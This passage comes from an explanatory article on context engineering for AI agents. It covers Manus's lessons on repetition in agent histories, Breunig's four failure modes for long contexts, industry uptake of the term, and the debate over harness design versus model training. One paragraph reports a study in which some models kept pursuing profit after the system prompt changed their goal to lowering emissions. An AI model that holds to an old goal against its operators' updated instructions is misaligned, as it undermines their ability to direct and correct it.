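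The form of the record also matters when an agent carries experience from one task to the next. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) stored raw records of earlier tasks, drew lessons from them when needed, and discarded the lessons after one use. This method had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. A stored lesson can be wrong and lead to new records that seem to confirm it, so keeping the raw record of a failure may be safer than keeping the model's explanation of it.

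### Breaking up repetitive patterns

Builders often put a few worked examples in a prompt so that the model will imitate them, a technique called few-shot prompting. Ji warns that an agent's own history can accidentally have the same effect. He gives the example of Manus reviewing a batch of 20 resumes. By the twelfth, the context contains 11 similar rounds of opening a file, reading it and recording a verdict. Manus would often repeat the same actions simply because they were in its context, which led it to overgeneralize or sometimes make things up. If the first 11 candidates were all software engineers, for instance, the agent might judge a designer by the same criteria.

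There is good evidence that models continue patterns in this way. Sinha and colleagues' models picked up a habit of making errors, and some of Menon and colleagues' models picked up another agent's drift. Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The thinking version of Sonnet usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. An agent reviewing resumes has a weaker cue than a new system prompt, since nothing indicates that the twelfth candidate needs different treatment.

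Ji's remedy is to add small, controlled variations to the actions and observations in the context. The harness might use several templates for the same kind of result, change the wording, or slightly vary the order and layout.

Varying the templates can be reconciled with his advice to turn the same data into the same text every time if the harness chooses a template when it first adds a record and never changes it afterwards. For example, it could choose the template by step number, so that neighboring records look different but each one stays the same in every later call. If it rebuilt the context with new random templates for each call, only the opening prompt would stay cached, and Manus would lose most of the saving.

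The remedy is harder to reconcile with Ji's use of imitation elsewhere. When Manus shortens its history, it keeps recent tool calls in full so that the model will copy them. Varying their form could teach the model to write invalid calls. It would be safer to vary the observations, which the harness writes anyway, and leave the structure of the calls alone.

Even then, the remedy may not address the cause. The agent reviewing resumes makes the same decisions in the same order, and a new layout doesn't change those decisions. Extra text can also cause errors. When Serval put a block of irrelevant material before each ledger record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. Those blocks were much larger than the variations Ji has in mind, so the result doesn't refute him, but it is a reason to keep the variations small.

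The risk of imitation is well supported, but the remedy is untested. Ji gives no measurements for this lesson, and none of the experiments above compares the same agent with uniform and varied histories.

Manus has since built a feature called Wide Research that could avoid this problem. According to yuntaozhang999's transcript of the October talk, Ji said that the main agent splits a job among several sub-agents and defines the fields each has to fill in. If each resume went to a separate sub-agent that saw only its own instructions and file, no sub-agent would have earlier reviews to copy. Ji didn't present the feature as a fix for repetition, and sub-agents that can't see the other candidates need explicit criteria to apply the same standard.

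## How agent builders took up the post and argued over its approach

### The origin of the term

"Context engineering" was already popular when Ji put it in his title. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, used the term in early 2023. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, revived it in the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*. Lance Martin, an engineer at LangChain, which makes software for building agents, credits Karpathy with coining the term, but Goodside used it about two years earlier. In yuntaozhang999's transcript of the October 2025 talk, Martin dates the rise in Google searches for it to around May 2025.

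Martin's essay on the subject, which Latent Space's *Context Engineering for Agents* links to, is dated 23 June. LangChain's *Context Engineering* (2025) followed on 2 July, 16 days before Ji's post. LangChain's post quotes Karpathy's description of the work as "filling the context window with just the right information for the next step." The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can receive at once.

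In Chroma's *Lance Martin on the Current State of Agents* (2026), an interview with Jeff Huber of the search software company, Martin explained why the term "context engineering" caught on. He had turned a fixed research workflow into an agent that searched the web in a loop until it was done. A single run used hundreds of thousands of tokens and cost about $3. Better instructions alone couldn't fix that, because search results kept piling up in the context.

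In September 2025, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* distinguished context engineering from prompt engineering, which means writing and organizing a model's instructions. Context engineering also covers tools, outside data and the message history, and it continues after the prompt is written because the builder has to decide again before every call what the agent should see. Anthropic advises looking for the smallest set of useful tokens that makes the desired result likely.

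Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering 2.0*, argue that the practice is more than 20 years old. They count the context-aware computing of the 1990s as part of it, when designers had to translate people's intentions into menus, sensor readings and other inputs that a simple machine could handle. They formally define context engineering as taking a task and raw information about everything relevant to an interaction, and producing a function that processes the information for that task. The function can combine any number of operations, such as collecting, storing, selecting and sharing information. This definition connects agents to an older field, but it is too general to help a builder decide whether to summarize a web page or keep it in full.

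### Breunig's four failure modes

On 22 June 2025, the writer Drew Breunig published *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*, which described four ways a long context can go wrong. The programmer Simon Willison, posting on Hacker News as simonw, said the essay and the buzzword "context engineering" appeared at the same time by coincidence. The essay still gave builders names for problems that Ji described a month later.

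Context poisoning happens when an error gets into the context and the model keeps referring to it. In *The State of Context Engineering* (2026), Breunig gives his favorite example, from Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on a Pokémon game. The player has to give a thirsty guard lemonade in the original 1996 game, but tea in the 2004 remake. The agent started treating the tea as necessary and spent many hours looking for it.

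Context distraction happens when the context grows so long that the model relies too much on it and too little on what it learned in training. The same Gemini agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its context grew well past 100,000 tokens. Google's researchers called this observation anecdotal.

Breunig uses "context confusion" for cases where irrelevant material makes the output worse. In one test, a compressed version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B failed a query when researchers gave it all 46 of a benchmark's tools, and succeeded when they gave it 19. Both sets fitted easily into its context window.

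In a context clash, parts of the context contradict each other. Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce gave models benchmark questions split across several messages instead of all at once. Scores fell by an average of 39%, and OpenAI's o3 dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. The models had tried to answer before they had enough information, and their wrong answers stayed in the context and influenced the final one.

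Ji's advice to vary the record addresses distraction, and his advice on tools addresses confusion. Keeping failed actions, as he recommends, could lead to poisoning, but the error messages he keeps with them make that less likely.

Breunig's evidence is uneven. The Llama result comes from one query to a very small model, and he acknowledges that large models are getting better at ignoring irrelevant material. The result on split questions is stronger evidence, because the researchers tested a range of models on several benchmarks.

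### What builders took from Manus

The clearest record of the post's influence comes from Martin, who said at the start of the October talk, a public LangChain webinar he gave with Ji, that it had "influenced me a lot." Ji had reread his post beforehand and thought most of it still held up, so he spent his half hour on newer ideas, including compaction and the small set of basic tools.

In July, LangChain sorted context engineering techniques into four groups: writing information outside the context, selecting what to bring in, compressing it, and isolating it in separate contexts. By October, Martin had added a fifth, caching, which he associated with Manus.

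In the January 2026 interview with Chroma, he also credited Manus with the idea of giving an agent a few general tools and leaving everything else to programs on its computer. He had once assumed that every new action would need its own tool. Tool definitions use a lot of tokens. Those for the 35 tools in GitHub's MCP server alone take up about 35,000, three and a half times as many as the whole opening prompt in the 50-call example.

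Researchers have used the post too. Lumer and colleagues cite Ji several times, including for his warning about timestamps. They built their test agent with Deep Agents, a LangChain toolkit that Martin had worked on. The openJiuwen team at Huawei took up recitation.

In December 2025, Philipp Schmid, who writes a blog for AI developers, published a sequel, *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2*, which passes on much of what Ji said in the webinar but changes some details. Ji had estimated that a third of the actions in some early tasks only updated the to-do list, but Schmid writes that the list wasted about 30% of the tokens. Ji said quality typically starts to fall at 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, while Schmid puts the point at around 256,000 or less. Ji's own figures were rough, so neither version is reliable as a measurement.

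Other ideas in the post were already in use elsewhere. LangChain's July article describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept standing instructions in a file and summarized the conversation once it filled 95% of the context window. Anthropic's research agent saved its plan outside the context because anything beyond 200,000 tokens would be lost. Ji therefore didn't originate the use of files as memory, but he argued unusually clearly that an agent should be able to restore whatever it removes from its context.

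Anthropic's September article recommends several of the same things as Ji's post, such as keeping file paths and web links in the context and loading the contents when needed, but it doesn't discuss caching, which Ji puts first. The article doesn't name Manus or Ji, and the overlap probably comes from both companies working on the same problem.

The two companies also disagree about old tool results. Anthropic questions why an agent would need to see a raw result from far back in the history again, and calls clearing such results one of the safest ways to shorten a context. Ji insists that cleared results be recoverable. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues observed frequent rereading, which supports him.

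### Shaping the context or training the model

Ji originally argued against training a model because his startup's training cycles were slow and the next general model could make his own obsolete. He writes that Manus should instead benefit as models improve.

In October he extended the argument to companies that already have a successful product and want to fine-tune an open model on their own data. He called this "another trap" and said his team had tried it. According to yuntaozhang999's transcript, he was objecting to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A company usually has to commit to a fixed set of tools, define success by what its product does now, and generate many attempts.

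MCP undermined all of that for Manus, because users could now connect tools the company had never seen. A company can test whether its agent filled in a spreadsheet correctly, but it can't write a test for every tool a user might add. The model would also get plenty of practice with some tools and hardly any with others. Ji said a company that trained for tools in general would be duplicating the work of the model companies.

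This argument is strongest for general agents like Manus. It applies less to a product with a fixed set of tools, or to one narrow job inside an agent. LangChain reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses a fine-tuned model to summarize work when one agent hands over to another. That job changes little when users add tools, so a company can train a model for it and still use another company's model for the main agent.

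Martin raised a harder objection near the end of the webinar. Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, so it can train the model inside its own harness, on the tools the agent will use. Manus can't do that with a rented model. Ji replied that a company with enough resources could try reinforcement learning, but that model companies were already doing this for everyone. Manus was looking for ways to learn from users without changing a model's weights. For example, many users had to tell the agent which font to use for Chinese, Japanese or Korean text in charts, and the company wanted to apply such corrections for everyone.

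The reply explains why Manus shouldn't train a model, but Anthropic still has its advantage. Martin then asked whether Manus could benefit from Claude's training by giving its tools the same names as Claude Code's. Ji said he had no clear answer, but that his team avoided using the same names because a model trained on one version of a tool might misuse another with different settings. If he is right, some of what a model learns in its maker's harness doesn't carry over to other companies' products and may even cause errors in them.

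Some evidence suggests that outsiders can still compete. In 2026, the investor Tunguz reported in *aftermarket harnesses* that Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher in Cursor, then a rival coding tool, than in Claude Code, and that GPT-5.5 nearly doubled its score for working code when it ran outside Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The scores come from a security company's coding benchmark, so they may not apply to general agents, but they suggest that a well-designed harness can outweigh the benefit of training a model in its maker's harness.

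Tunguz also reports that Claude Code gets a cache hit rate of about 96% in real sessions. Its sub-agents can start from a context that is 99% identical to the main agent's, which saves 90% of the cost and avoids much of the expense Ji described for sub-agents with their own prompts and tools. This depends on how the harness is designed, so companies that rent their models can do the same.

### Whether better models make the work unnecessary

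Ji ended his part of the webinar by warning against "context over-engineering." He said the biggest improvements since Manus launched had come from simplifying the system, removing tricks and trusting the model more. The team had rebuilt the agent five times between March and October.

Ji gave no measurements, and the models improved over the same months, which Martin suggested was probably a large part of why Manus could remove things. Ji said the company first judged quality with public benchmarks such as GAIA, but found that users disliked some of the models that scored well on it. It now relies mainly on users' one-to-five-star ratings of completed tasks, along with automated tests and interns who judge things like the look of a website.

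Ji's team tests whether a design will last by keeping the harness the same and swapping in weaker and stronger models. If one design scores 60 with a weak model and 64 with a strong one, while another scores 55 and 70, Ji would consider the second more future-proof, because next year's cheap model may be as good as this year's best. The test is sensible and easy to run, but it can only compare existing models. Comparing 2025 models would not have shown, for example, that newer Claude models would reject the prefilled replies Ji recommended.

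Model companies may also absorb some of the work. In the Chroma interview, Huber suggested as a rule of thumb that if a program can check whether a decision was right, model companies can train for it and eventually will. Martin agreed, and expected models to learn when to move old results into files or hand a job to a sub-agent. Personal memory seemed harder to both of them. A shellfish allergy matters in every conversation about food, while an enthusiasm for Greek cooking may pass in a month, and only the user knows which will last. If they are right, the boundary between application and model will keep moving, though Ji told builders to be firm about it.

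Osmani (2026), however, recommends in *Agent Harness Engineering* that whenever an agent makes a mistake, the builder should change the harness so that the mistake can't happen again. Over time, this makes the harness larger, and Schmid thinks a harness that grows more complex while models improve is probably over-engineered. Builders can follow both pieces of advice if they test old fixes against each new model and remove those it no longer needs.

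In October 2026, Breunig said he expected giving clear, consistent instructions to remain difficult however good models get, because people often fail to make themselves understood even to each other. He has a stake in the question because he is editing a handbook on context engineering. His comparison with human communication is still persuasive about instructions, but it is little help in judging whether builders will have to manage caches and tool lists by hand.

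He also argues that new capabilities bring new problems. Million-token context windows encouraged builders to put everything into the context, which left more room for errors and contradictions. Breunig similarly turns off the memory feature in chatbots because it mixes up its notes on his work with its notes on a project he is doing with his son.
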